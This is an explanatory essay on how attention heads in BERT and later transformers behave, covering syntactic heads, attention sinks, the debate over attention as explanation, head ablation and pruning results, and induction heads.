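BERT has no causal mask, so a token can attend to words on either side of it. It was trained on 3.3 billion tokens of English to fill in words hidden from the input and to judge whether the second part of an input followed the first in the source or was a random paragraph. Neither task uses grammatical labels. Each input begins with a special start token, and a separator token ends each part.

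To score the heads, Clark and colleagues ran BERT on Wall Street Journal sentences from the Penn Treebank, with labels linking each word to the word it depends on. In "she read the letter", "letter" depends on "read" as its direct object, and "the" depends on "letter" as its determiner. Linguists call the word that another depends on its head, but this section uses "governor" to avoid confusion with attention heads. For each word, Clark and colleagues took the other word that an attention head weighted most as that head's prediction of the governor. They also scored every head in the opposite direction, from governor to dependent. This procedure involves no training, so a high score cannot come from a classifier that learned the grammar itself.

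Many words are a predictable distance from the words they depend on grammatically, so a head could score well by always attending to the same relative position. Clark and colleagues therefore compared each head with the best fixed offset. For direct objects, that offset was two words to the left, which finds the verb 40.0% of the time.

| Relation | Best head | Accuracy | Best fixed offset |
|---|---|---|---|
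| Determiner to noun | layer 8, head 11 | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object to verb | layer 8, head 10 | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Passive auxiliary to verb | layer 4, head 10 | 82.5% | 40.5% |
| Preposition to its object | layer 9, head 6 | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Adjective to noun | layer 4, head 10 | 75.6% | 68.3% |
| Noun to the noun it modifies | layer 4, head 10 | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| Subject to verb | layer 8, head 2 | 58.5% | 45.5% |
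| All relations together | layer 7, head 6 | 34.5% | 26.3% |

The results for determiners, direct objects and prepositions are impressive for a model that wasn't trained on parse trees. But no head is good at grammar in general. Clark and colleagues write that for many relations the best head only slightly beats the fixed-offset baseline, but they don't say how many. Of the 14 relations they list, the best head beats the baseline by less than 10 points on six and by more than 30 on seven, with subjects in between. These figures probably overstate how well the heads do across all relations, because some of the 14 were chosen for the heads' good results.

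"What Does BERT Look At?" also tested coreference, which means linking a mention such as "she" or "the company" to an earlier mention of the same thing. One head in layer 5 picked a correct earlier mention 65% of the time. Accuracy was 27% for always choosing the nearest mention, 52% for choosing the nearest one with the same main word, and 69% for a simple system of four rules.

Combining the heads recovers more of the grammar than examining them one at a time. Clark and colleagues trained a linear combination of the 144 heads' attention weights to find each word's governor, the word it depends on grammatically, and it was right for 61% of words. Adding word vectors raised the accuracy to 77%. The same method reached only 30% on a copy of BERT whose parameters were random apart from its embeddings, so most of the accuracy comes from what BERT learned.

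### The best of 144 heads

For each relation, the table shows the highest-scoring of 144 heads, each scored in two directions, so some of that head's lead is luck. If all 144 heads had a true accuracy of 50% on some relation, and each were scored on 100 examples with independent errors, the standard error would be 5 points and the best head would typically score about 63%. With 10,000 examples, it would score about 51%. Luck of this kind cannot explain 86.8% against 40.0% for a relation as common as the direct object, though it could matter for rare relations. Choosing the heads on half of the sentences and scoring them on the other half would remove this effect, but Clark and colleagues describe no such split.

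Among 144 different attention patterns, a few are likely to match some grammatical relation for reasons that have little to do with grammar. Testing more sentences would not expose such a coincidence if it holds throughout the language. The offset baseline rules out only the simplest reason, a fixed distance between the two words. The head that scores 94.3% on determiners may just attend to the next noun, which is the governor of most determiners but is not always the same distance away.

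The table is also organised by relation, whereas a claim that a head is specialised has to cover everything the head does. Head 10 of layer 4 scores highest on adjectives, nouns that modify nouns, auxiliaries and passive auxiliaries. For all four, the best offset is one word to the right, and for nouns that modify nouns the head does no better than that offset. "Attends to a later word that this word belongs with" would probably describe the head better than any of the four labels. Clark and colleagues also compared the attention patterns of every pair of heads and found that heads in the same layer often had similar patterns. This counts somewhat against even the easiest of the five claims, that heads attend to different positions.

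Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021), in *The heads hypothesis*, replaced the contest for first place with a test that any number of heads could pass. They defined four roles by the tokens that a head should attend to: nearby tokens, grammatically related tokens, tokens in the same sentence, or the start and separator tokens. A head's score for a role on a given input is

score = (average weight on the role's tokens) / (average weight on all tokens)

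A score of 3 means that the role's tokens get three times the attention they would get if it were spread evenly. Pande and colleagues computed the scores on 1,000 inputs from each of four language tasks, using a version of BERT fine-tuned for that task. They assigned a role to a head only if a one-tailed test at the 5% level rejected the hypothesis that its mean score was 3 or less. Without the test, a few very high scores could raise a head's average above 3, because scores varied widely between inputs.

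Pande and colleagues tested each head separately for each of four roles, so a head could have several roles or none. Averaged over the four tasks, 73% of heads passed the test for attending to the start and separator tokens, and only 9% had no role. Of the heads with a grammatical role, 71% also passed the test for attending to nearby tokens. When they split the four roles into nine finer ones, one head in layer 7 qualified for eight of them.

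These figures are weaker evidence against one role per head than they look, because the roles overlap by definition. Grammatically related words are often next to each other, and Pande and colleagues suggest that a head attending to nearby tokens will also pick up related ones. The head with eight roles may be polysemantic, or it may have one broad behaviour that satisfies all eight definitions. Testing it on sentences where the related words are far apart would help distinguish these possibilities.

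The threshold is also easier to pass for some roles than for others. In an input of 30 tokens, a head reaches a score of 3 by giving 10% of its attention to a single related word, but it must give 50% to a neighbourhood of five tokens. If every head scored exactly at the threshold, running 144 tests per role at the 5% level could produce about seven false passes. This seems a minor problem, since only 1.8% of the p-values fell between 0.05 and 0.95. A pass is unlikely to be due to chance variation in the inputs, but a head that passes can still give most of its attention to tokens outside the role.

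### Why heads attend to separators

Clark and colleagues found that more than half of BERT's attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to separator tokens, which have no meaning. A typical input of 128 tokens contains two separators, so an even spread would give them about 1.6%.

Clark and colleagues suggested that attending to a separator is a "no-op", an operation that does nothing. A head with nothing relevant to attend to still has to put its weight somewhere. In the direct-object head, for example, objects attend to their verbs, while words that are not nouns mostly attend to a separator. Clark and colleagues also calculated how much a small change in each attention weight would affect BERT's error, and from layer 5 onwards the effect was very small for attention to separators. Another possible explanation is that separators collect a summary of the text for other heads to read. In that case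 they should attend widely to the text, but in the heads that attend heavily to separators, the separators put over 90% of their attention on themselves and each other.

Attention to the separators is a no-op of this kind only if their value vectors are short after the head's output matrix transforms them. For example, a token with a weight of 0.8 and a transformed vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.08. A token with a weight of 0.1 and a transformed vector of length 2 contributes a vector of length 0.2, which is two and a half times as long despite having an eighth of the weight.

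In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) measured BERT's attention weights and the lengths of the transformed vectors they multiply, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. Separators had large weights but made small contributions. Their vectors tended to be shorter where the attention was greater, with a rank correlation of −0.69 between weight and length, compared with −0.06 for ordinary tokens. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, although they did not receive less attention. Neither effect is visible in an attention map, which shows only the weights.

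Multiplying attention weights by vector lengths makes attention maps more useful. In a German-to-English translation model, Kobayashi and colleagues matched source words to translated words more accurately this way than with the weights alone. The corrected map is still incomplete, because a long vector that is the same in every text gives later layers no information about the current text, and two long vectors can cancel each other out.

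### Attention sinks in later language models

Language models that generate text from left to right show a similar pattern at the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. Xiao and colleagues coined the term while trying to process long texts efficiently by storing only recent keys and values. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) recounts that this worked until the first few tokens dropped out of the store, and then perplexity rose by orders of magnitude. Keeping the first four tokens in the store solved the problem.

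Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) report in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that almost 80% of the attention in Llama 405B goes to the start token in a typical prompt. They connect this with the no-op in BERT and give an example from the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B. One head there attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the start token. The apostrophe has the longest value vector and the start token the shortest, so the head adds very little unless the previous token is an apostrophe. An attention map of a text without apostrophes would not show the head's role.

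A proof now supports the no-op account, at least for a simple task. In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Ran-Milo (2026) considers a model that must output the average of the tokens so far when it reaches a trigger token, and zero everywhere else. If a head in a one-layer model put its spare attention on ordinary tokens, their values would have to be close to zero to keep the output at zero, but then they could not supply the content for the average at the trigger. Only the start token can have a value near zero without removing content that the average needs. Ran-Milo proves that any one-layer softmax model that solves the task almost perfectly must, with high probability over the inputs, put nearly all its attention on the start token at every non-trigger position. For deeper models, the theorem guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some position.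 A variant of attention whose weights need not sum to one solves the task without a sink.

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points to the causal mask as the reason the first token becomes the sink. Under this mask, every later token can attend to the first one, but the first can attend only to itself. Diffusion language models, which revise a whole text over several steps, have no such mask, and *One Token Is Enough* (2026) notes that their sinks move between positions. BERT has no causal mask either, and its heads use separator tokens as sinks.

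*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that the sink in Llama-2-7B forms around layer 2, where attention to the first token jumps just as the vector at that token becomes very long. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) attributes such jumps to a few early feed-forward blocks. After rescaling, the enlarged vectors are nearly identical whatever the prompt, so their keys are nearly constant, and many heads have queries that match them. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's keys and values are much shorter than those of other tokens, even though its vector in the residual stream is long.

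Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are useful because they limit how much tokens mix. Repeated averaging over many layers makes the vectors at different positions more alike, and heads that attend mostly to a sink slow this down. When they changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the model when they had removed the start token. But removing it also gives the model an unfamiliar kind of input, which may account for some of the difference.

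Not everyone accepts that sinks are idle. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* describes another interpretation, in which the sink stores information that the model retrieves later, and *BOS Summary* (2026) cites an analysis in which the sink holds global information that affects the output. A fixed start token in a causal model can hardly do either, because it receives nothing from the rest of the text and so its value in any given head is always the same. It could still supply a useful constant, and sinks at later positions, such as image patches in models that process images, could hold information about the input.

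### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention to a word explains a model's prediction, such as whether a model that attends to "waste" in a film review judged the review negative because of that word. They mainly tested recurrent classifiers, which process a text in both directions and produce a vector for each word. A single attention mechanism averages these vectors, and the model bases its prediction on the result.

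Jain and Wallace kept the word vectors fixed and changed the attention weights. First they shuffled each text's weights 100 times at random. Then they searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the predicted probabilities by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). The model gave one review a 0.01 probability of being positive, both with the original weights, which highlighted "waste", and with different weights, which highlighted "was". Shuffling this review's weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They found very different weights that gave nearly the same predictions for many texts in most of their datasets. The clearest exception was diagnosing diabetes from hospital notes, where moving attention away from a few telltale words changed positive predictions.

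The likely reason is that the vector at "was" already contains information from the surrounding words, including "waste". If nearly every vector in the review points towards "negative", so does any weighted average of them. Jain and Wallace offer this kind of explanation, and one of their comparisons supports it. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention weights and a gradient-based measure of each word's importance was about 0.37 in the recurrent model and about 0.65 in a simpler model that did not mix words before attention.

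Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlations convincing but objected to the swapped weights. A trained model computes its weights with parameters it learned jointly with the rest of the model, whereas Jain and Wallace picked new weights for each text separately. An average review in their data has 179 tokens and the output is a single number, so we should expect many sets of weights to give the same answer, and a second possible explanation does not make the first one false.

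They also checked whether the tasks needed attention at all. With equal weights on every word, the F1 score for sorting news articles fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so results on such a task are weak evidence about whether attention explains anything. For a fairer test, they trained a second model to reproduce the first one's predictions with different attention weights. This worked, but the weights could not differ as much as those Jain and Wallace had found for each text separately.

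Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave each set of weights to a simple network that saw every word in isolation. On film reviews it scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones. The original weights had evidently picked out informative words. The alternatives did just as well in one of the four tasks, diagnosing anaemia. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention can offer a plausible explanation, but that anyone looking for the one true explanation should be wary. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) altered the weights of trained text classifiers and likewise found that attention is only a noisy predictor of the importance of inputs.

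This debate mostly used recurrent classifiers with one attention mechanism, as *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) notes, and BERT is a different kind of model. The problem of mixed vectors still applies fully. By layer 8 of BERT, the vector at "read" contains information from across the sentence, so a head that attends to that position may be using something other than the verb. The finding that weights are easy to swap does not automatically apply, because Jain and Wallace changed the last step before a simple output, whereas changing the pattern in a transformer head affects every layer above it.

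*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied a language model instructed not to use a certain word. In the cases where the model was most inclined to use the word, attention to that word in the instruction averaged 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it obeyed. Attention to "Do not" averaged 0.006 in both cases. These averages over heads could hide a difference in one or two heads, but a map of the average would not have shown whether the model would obey.

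Clark and colleagues knew of Jain and Wallace's results but replied that their own purpose was to find out what BERT had learned. They counted a head that tracks direct objects as a finding even if BERT does not always use it for a prediction. That is reasonable, but it leaves open whether BERT depends on the head. A stronger test would be to remove the head and measure what gets worse.

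## Removing heads from trained models

Ablation, the removal of a head's output, can show whether a model depends on that head. Researchers must choose what replaces the output. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the head's average output over many texts, and resample ablation uses the head's output on a different text. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also lists optimal ablation, which uses whichever constant harms the model's predictions least.

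The choice of what replaces a head's output can change the result a great deal. Suppose that a head writes 5.2 along some direction of the residual stream at a plural noun and 4.8 at a singular one, and that the two are equally common. Zero ablation shifts the stream by about 5, mean ablation shifts it by 0.2, and resampling shifts it by 0.4 half the time and otherwise not at all. All three remove the information about whether the noun is plural. But zero ablation also removes a constant of about 5 that the later layers received throughout training, so the model may get worse for reasons unrelated to plurals. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) warns that a zero can itself act as a strong and unusual signal. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) cut models down to the components needed for one task, and had to keep more components under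 zero ablation than under mean ablation.

Replacing a head's output with its mean can also produce an unnatural value. If a head outputs 5 and −5 equally often, the mean is 0, which it never outputs. Resampling, which substitutes the head's output from another input, always supplies a realistic value, but often the wrong one for the current input. For example, a signal for "singular" at a plural noun may do more harm than no signal.

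The best-known studies of head removal replaced a head's output with zeros. This tends to exaggerate the head's importance, so their findings that removal was harmless are more credible than their findings that it caused damage.

### One head at a time

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) zeroed heads in two trained models without further training. One was the large version of the 2017 translation model, which translates English into French and has 16 heads per attention layer. It has 96 heads that attend within the source sentence, 96 within the translation, and 96 from the translation to the source (encoder-decoder attention). The other was the 144-head BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

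Removing a single head usually made little difference to either model. The translation model had a BLEU score of 36.05 and 96 heads that attend within the source sentence. Removing any one of these heads changed the score significantly, at the 1% level, in only eight cases, and in four of those the score rose. The largest loss was 0.53 points. With 96 tests at this level, chance alone would produce about one significant result. The effects were fairly consistent across texts, with a correlation above 0.5 between the results for news and for Reddit comments.

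An average score can hide the effect of a head that matters only occasionally. If a head improves BLEU by 10 points on 1% of sentences and has no effect on the rest, removing it lowers the overall score by roughly 0.1 points, which is smaller than any of the changes that reached significance. Gemma 7B's apostrophe head would likewise look useless on a test set without apostrophes.

Michel and colleagues then reduced one layer at a time to its single best head. BERT's accuracy did not change significantly for any layer, and the largest drop was 0.96 points. Reducing most layers of the translation model also made little difference, but reducing the last encoder-decoder layer lowered its score by 13.56 BLEU. They had chosen each layer's best head on the same sentences they used for scoring, so they repeated the test with separate sentences. This time, translation got significantly worse for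 half of the layers, and the loss for the last encoder-decoder layer rose to 18.89 BLEU. BERT still showed no significant change.

### Unused or redundant

A head that a model can lose without harm may be unused, contributing nothing to the predictions, or redundant, contributing something that other heads also supply. Kadem and Zheng (2026) point out in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that removing heads one at a time cannot distinguish the two cases. If two heads both mark plural nouns, the model can lose either one, and the damage appears only when both are removed. Unused heads can be removed in any combination without harm.

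Michel and colleagues tested combinations by removing heads from the whole model in steps of 10%, starting with the least important. To rank the heads, they multiplied each head's output by a mask ξ_h, which is 1 when the head is on and 0 when it is off, and computed

I_h = average over texts of |∂L/∂ξ_h|

where L is the model's error on a text. This estimates the effect of switching a head off from the effect of turning it down very slightly. Taking absolute values prevents texts on which the head helps from cancelling those on which it hurts. One forward and one backward pass per text give the scores of all heads at once, whereas testing every head separately takes hundreds of runs.

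The translation model could lose about 20% of its heads without noticeable harm, and BERT could lose about 40%, or up to 60% on a sentiment task. Removing more heads made performance fall sharply. Most heads can therefore be removed individually, but far fewer can be removed together. Further training cannot explain this difference, because no weights changed. The difference is good evidence of redundancy, although part of it may come from small losses adding up. For example, a hundred losses of 0.05 BLEU, each too small to detect, would total 5 points if they simply added.

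Encoder-decoder attention was again the most fragile. Removing more than 60% of its heads made translation quality collapse, while the model still scored around 30 BLEU after losing 80% of the heads in either kind of self-attention. The decoder receives the source sentence only through encoder-decoder attention, so no other part of the model can replace it.

The surplus of heads develops during training. In a smaller German-to-English model, pruning after the first two passes through the data lowered the BLEU score in proportion to the number of heads removed, whatever their importance scores. From the tenth pass onwards, the model could lose up to 40% of its heads and keep 85 to 90% of its BLEU score. Adler's capacity argument also implies that some heads can be removed safely. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) illustrates the simplest case with a toy model, in which about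 H − F heads were surplus when H heads had F hidden features to detect.

### Pruning with further training

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) studied the 48 encoder heads of base-size translation models, mainly from English to Russian, to learn what the important heads do. They identified these heads by tracing the score of the model's top prediction backwards through the network and dividing it among the parts that contributed to it. In each layer, a few heads received far larger shares of this score than the rest.

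Voita and colleagues identified three roles among these heads:

- A positional head gives its largest weight to the same neighbouring position, either the one before or the one after, at least 90% of the time.
- A syntactic head finds words in a particular grammatical relation at least 10% more accurately than the best fixed offset. In the model trained on film subtitles, for instance, the best head linked objects to their verbs 84% of the time, against 46% for the offset.
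- A rare-word head, one in the first layer of each model, attends to the least frequent words. In the subtitle model it picked the rarest token in 66% of the sentences tested and one of the two rarest in 83%.

They then multiplied each head's output by a gate g_i and let training decide which gates to close. Ideally the training objective would include a penalty for every open gate, known as an L0 penalty, but a count of open gates jumps from one whole number to the next and so gives training no slope to follow. Voita and colleagues made the gates random instead. Each gate's value comes from a distribution between 0 and 1, stretched slightly past both ends and then clipped, so that values of exactly 0 and exactly 1 both have a real chance of occurring. The probability that a gate is open changes smoothly, and the objective can penalise it:

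L = translation error + λ Σ_i P(g_i ≠ 0)

A larger λ closes more gates. Nearly every gate ended up almost always open or almost always closed, so the final model is an ordinary transformer with fewer heads.

The gates and the encoder were trained together, starting from a fully trained model, while the decoder was kept fixed. On the WMT translation data, the model lost only 0.15 BLEU with 38 of its 48 encoder heads removed. On subtitles, which have shorter sentences, it lost 0.25 BLEU with 44 removed.

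Pruning removed the heads with clear positional and syntactic roles last. When the subtitle model was down to 17 encoder heads, all the roles were still present, including the rare-word role. This is stronger evidence than any attention map that models depend on heads with recognisable roles. It is still indirect, because BLEU doesn't measure whether losing a syntactic head causes syntactic errors specifically. (Kadem and Zheng describe positional heads as among the least important in this study, which contradicts the original paper.)

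When all 144 heads had gates, the model lost encoder self-attention heads first and kept encoder-decoder attention heads longest, in line with Michel and colleagues' results. Decoder self-attention heads lasted almost as long as encoder-decoder heads on WMT, but only slightly longer than encoder self-attention heads on subtitles.

The 38 encoder heads that were removed, out of 48, may have contributed to the original model. The encoder kept training while the gates closed, so the remaining heads could take over functions from those that were removed. Voita and colleagues found that as the number of heads fell, some positional heads began to track grammatical relations as well. Their model lost 0.15 BLEU points with 21% of its encoder heads left, while Michel and colleagues' model, which was not trained further to adapt to the removals, lost about 6 with 20% left. The two studies used different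 models and different ways of choosing heads, so adaptation may not account for the whole gap.

A small experiment in *Choosing the Number of Attention Heads from Intrinsic Dimension* (2026) measures adaptation more directly. Four-layer classifiers with 32 heads averaged 81.95% accuracy. Cutting them to 10 heads lowered this to 71.69%, and fine-tuning raised it to 81.50%, so about 10 points of the pruned models' accuracy came from further training.

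The evidence is mixed on whether training with many heads and then pruning works better than training with few from the start. Voita and colleagues pruned one model from 144 heads to 26, which lowered BLEU from 29.6 to 28.90. A model trained from scratch with the same 26 heads scored 28.41. In the small classifiers, however, training from scratch with 10 heads worked slightly better than pruning down to 10.

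### Large language models

Recent experiments have found many dispensable heads in larger models too. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) trained gates on the heads while keeping all of the model's own weights frozen, so the remaining heads' weights could not adapt. In GPT-2-XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, the gates removed 729 of 1,200 heads, and perplexity on Wikipedia text improved from 10.08 to 9.16. Removing 729 heads at random raised it to 146.82. The pruned model may have improved because choosing which heads to keep is itself a mild form of training, here on Wikipedia text.

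Whether a head is dispensable depends on the task, however. The 729 heads helped the model reproduce its training data. Given 16 tokens from that data, the full model could reproduce the next 16 exactly for 5,590 passages, while the pruned model could do so for only 315. Gates trained on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, turned off a different, smaller set of heads.

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, looked for unused heads among those that attend mostly to the start token. Removing any one of these heads barely changed accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They then removed many at once, at a pruning ratio of 12.5%, without retraining. The table gives the percentage scores before and after this pruning.

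| Model | Multiple choice, average of 8 tests | Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | Writing code (HumanEval) | Maths word problems (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 64.8 → 64.1 | 60.5 → 58.8 | 34.8 → 34.1 | 39.2 → 26.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3 → 66.9 | 70.4 → 63.4 | 36.6 → 32.9 | 49.1 → 44.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.9 → 64.3 | 44.2 → 37.6 | 75.0 → 54.3 | 86.1 → 31.7 |

Removing the heads barely changes scores on multiple-choice tests, but Qwen3-4B loses more than half of its score on maths problems. Summaries of long documents also got worse in all three models. *Unlocking Structured Pruning for Reasoning Language Models via Attention-Preserving MLP Trimming* (Lim, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that existing pruning methods can make performance collapse on competition mathematics, and its own method leaves attention intact. Removing attention does much less damage on simple tasks.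 In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), removing up to eight whole attention layers usually lowered scores on classification and multiple-choice tasks by less than 6 points. Accuracy on question answering fell steadily as more layers were removed, while accuracy on sentiment fluctuated.

Long answers may be vulnerable because they offer more chances to go wrong. If a solution takes 100 tokens and each has a 0.1% chance of containing a fatal error, about 90% of solutions succeed. If pruning raises that chance to 1%, only 37% do, even though the model is hardly any worse at choosing a single token. Another possible explanation is that Sok and colleagues selected the heads by their attention on MMLU questions, and a head that is idle on those questions might be useful in a written solution.

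Some experiments trace much of a model's mathematical performance to very few heads. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing one selected head from Llama 3.1 8B lowered its GSM8K score from 78.5 to 50.4, and removing five lowered it to 30.1 while reducing scores on other tasks by about one point. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) removed heads from layer 35 of Qwen3-8B and found that a few each lowered the GSM8K score by about 60 points, while most had little or no effect. Heads that shared keys and values caused similar damage when removed. Removing a head may also understate its importance, because the remaining heads can compensate without further training, as some do in GPT-2 small.

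A large drop in math accuracy after a head is removed does not prove that the head does mathematics. In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026), removing one head chosen for its apparent importance to reasoning cut GSM8K accuracy from 60.4% to 2.6% in one model and from 68.8% to 1.4% in another. But in the second model, removing one of three randomly picked early heads also lowered accuracy by 45 points. The paper draws no conclusion from these results and calls for comparisons with 10 to 20 random heads from the same part of the model. It also recommends checking whether the damaged model still produces answers in the right format, since a model that cannot do so will fail every problem even if its arithmetic is intact.

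## Induction heads and how heads combine across layers

Ablation can show that a model depends on a head but not how the head works, and some mechanisms require two heads in different layers. The best understood example is the induction head, which continues a sequence that has occurred before. If B followed A earlier in a text and A now appears again, an induction head raises the probability of B. Elhage and colleagues discovered these heads in small models with attention layers but no feed-forward layers, where they could trace the mechanism in the weights.

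### A repeated name, step by step

A reader who sees the text "Marlow Quill opened the shop. Later Marlow" would expect "Quill" next. If the name never occurred in the training data, the model can only get it from the first sentence. In this example, each word is one token, and so is the full stop.

A previous-token head in the first layer attends from every token to the one just before it. Its OV circuit writes the earlier token's identity into the residual stream, in different directions from those that encode the current token. After this layer, the vector at "Quill" encodes both "Quill" and the token before it, "Marlow".

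The induction head is in the second layer. It computes its query from the current token, the second "Marlow", and its keys from the marks the previous-token head left. Suppose a matching mark scores 6 and anything else scores 0.

| Token | Mark left by the previous-token head | Score from the second "Marlow" |
|---|---|---|
| Marlow | none | 0 |
| Quill | "Marlow" came before | 6 |
| opened | "Quill" came before | 0 |
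| the | "opened" came before | 0 |
| shop | "the" came before | 0 |
| . | "shop" came before | 0 |
| Later | "." came before | 0 |
| Marlow | "Later" came before | 0 |

Since e⁶ is about 403 and e⁰ is 1, "Quill" gets 403/410 of the attention, or 0.98. The induction head's OV circuit then raises the probability of whichever token the head attends to, so the model predicts "Quill". The same weights would work for any other pair of tokens.

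Without the previous-token head, there would be no marks, so all eight scores would be 0 and each position would get an attention weight of 0.125. The induction head would then copy an even blend of the whole text, even though its own parameters had not changed.

Often the current token has not occurred before. Elhage and colleagues report that the induction head then attends to the start token and does nothing, much as BERT's heads do with separators.

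### Query, key and value composition

When a later head uses what an earlier head wrote, the two heads compose. A head reads the residual stream through three matrices, so there are three ways to compose:

- In query composition (Q-composition), the earlier head's output enters the later head's query and changes which keys the current token matches.
- In key composition (K-composition), the earlier head's output enters the later head's keys and changes which queries a position matches.
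- In value composition (V-composition), the earlier head's output enters the later head's values and changes what information the later head moves.

The induction head in the example uses K-composition. Both Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends. In V-composition, the attention pattern stays the same and the later head moves information that the earlier head has already moved, so the pair acts like one extra head, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. Its attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns. For example, two previous-token heads in successive layers together move information from two tokens back.

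*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) explains that Q-composition can also produce induction. A first-layer head attends from the second "Marlow" to the first and copies that token's position, 1, into the residual stream. The later head turns this into a query for position 2 and so attends to "Quill". This works only if the residual stream contains position information, and rotary encoding does not add any.

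In some models, earlier heads must supply both the query and the key for a later head. A masked diffusion language model fills in hidden tokens, so the position it has to predict has no visible token from which to form a query. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) examined six such models and found that a first-layer head attending to a neighbouring token supplies both the query at the hidden position and the key at the answer. This route added between 2.7 and 8.3 to the attention score, and no other route added more than 2.4.

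### Why one layer is not enough

A head's attention score from position i to position j depends only on the vectors at i and j. Before the first layer, the vector at "Quill" contains no information about "Marlow", so no first-layer head can give "Quill" a higher score because "Marlow" came before it. A previous-token head in the same layer cannot supply this information, because heads in one layer do not receive each other's output.

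A one-layer model can still copy in a cruder way, by attending to earlier tokens that often follow the current one. In an example from Elhage and colleagues, the name "Ralph" is usually one token after a space but two tokens, "R" and "alph", without one. Some one-layer heads attend from "R" back to an earlier "Ralph" and predict "alph". This copying depends on pairings learned in training, whereas induction also works on pairs the model has never seen.

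To test this, Elhage and colleagues gave a two-layer model a sequence of random tokens, repeated three times. Statistics about which words usually follow which are useless on such input, but the induction heads still attended to the token that had followed the current one in an earlier copy.

### Reading the mechanism from the weights

A behavioural test of this kind does not show how a head finds the right position. For that, Elhage and colleagues multiplied out the weights of the two heads. Let e_i be the token vector at the current position and e_{j−1} the vector of the token just before position j. If the previous-token head puts all its weight on that token, the pair contributes

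e_i^T (W_Q^T W_K) (W_O W_V) e_{j−1}

to the score of position j. The first bracket belongs to the induction head and the second to the previous-token head. If the account is right, this number should be large when the two tokens are the same.

They first looked for pairs of heads that compose strongly, using the score

‖W_QK W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ ‖W_OV‖)

where W_QK and W_OV stand for the two brackets and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. From this they subtracted the value expected for random matrices. Then they expanded the product into a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary and computed its eigenvalues, as they had done to detect copying in OV circuits. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, while a table in which tokens mostly match themselves has mostly positive ones. All the induction heads had strongly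 positive eigenvalues both in this table and in their OV circuits.

Elhage and colleagues considered whether this was circular, since they had chosen these heads for their strong K-composition. They answered, convincingly I think, that the composition score measures only the size of the product, and a large product could just as well have made tokens attend less to their own copies.

The first published diagram of the composition scores showed only K-composition with a single first-layer head, but a bug had made the program compute a quantity that responds especially to induction. In the corrected diagram, the link to the previous-token head is just as important, but two of the induction heads also use a head that attends to the last several tokens. Explaining induction with one pair of heads is therefore a simplification, even in this tiny model.

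The same arrangement exists in larger models. *Talking Heads* (2024) identifies head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 as a previous-token head whose output enters the keys of head 5 in layer 5, an induction head.

Continuing a repeated phrase therefore takes at least two heads in sequence, and neither head's attention pattern explains it. A map of the previous-token head shows that it attends one place back whatever the text, but not that a later head uses the result to find repetitions. The induction head's map is more informative because it shows which token the model is about to copy. But it does not show why the head attends there, since the Q-composition and K-composition versions would both attend to "Quill". Elhage and colleagues présent induction heads as a lesson in how attention patterns can both inform and mislead.

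### An abrupt change during training

In their follow-up paper, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues tested whether induction heads explain in-context learning in general. They defined in-context learning as a model's ability to predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones, because it has more context to draw on. They measured this as how much lower the loss (the model's prediction error) is at the 500th token than at the 50th.

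Reading the weights is much harder in large models with feed-forward layers, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by behaviour. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head must attend to the token that came after the previous occurrence of the current token, and its output must make that token more likely.

Olsson et al. (2022) studied 34 transformers over the course of training. In models with two or more layers, induction heads formed abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. In the same window, in-context learning, measured as how much lower the loss is at the 500th token than at the 50th, rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. One-layer models formed no induction heads and never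 gained much in-context learning.

The change also made some predictions worse. In the opening of a Harry Potter book, "Mrs Dursley" occurs twice before the first "Mrs Potter". After the change, the models were worse at predicting "Potter" there, which is the mistake an induction head should cause.

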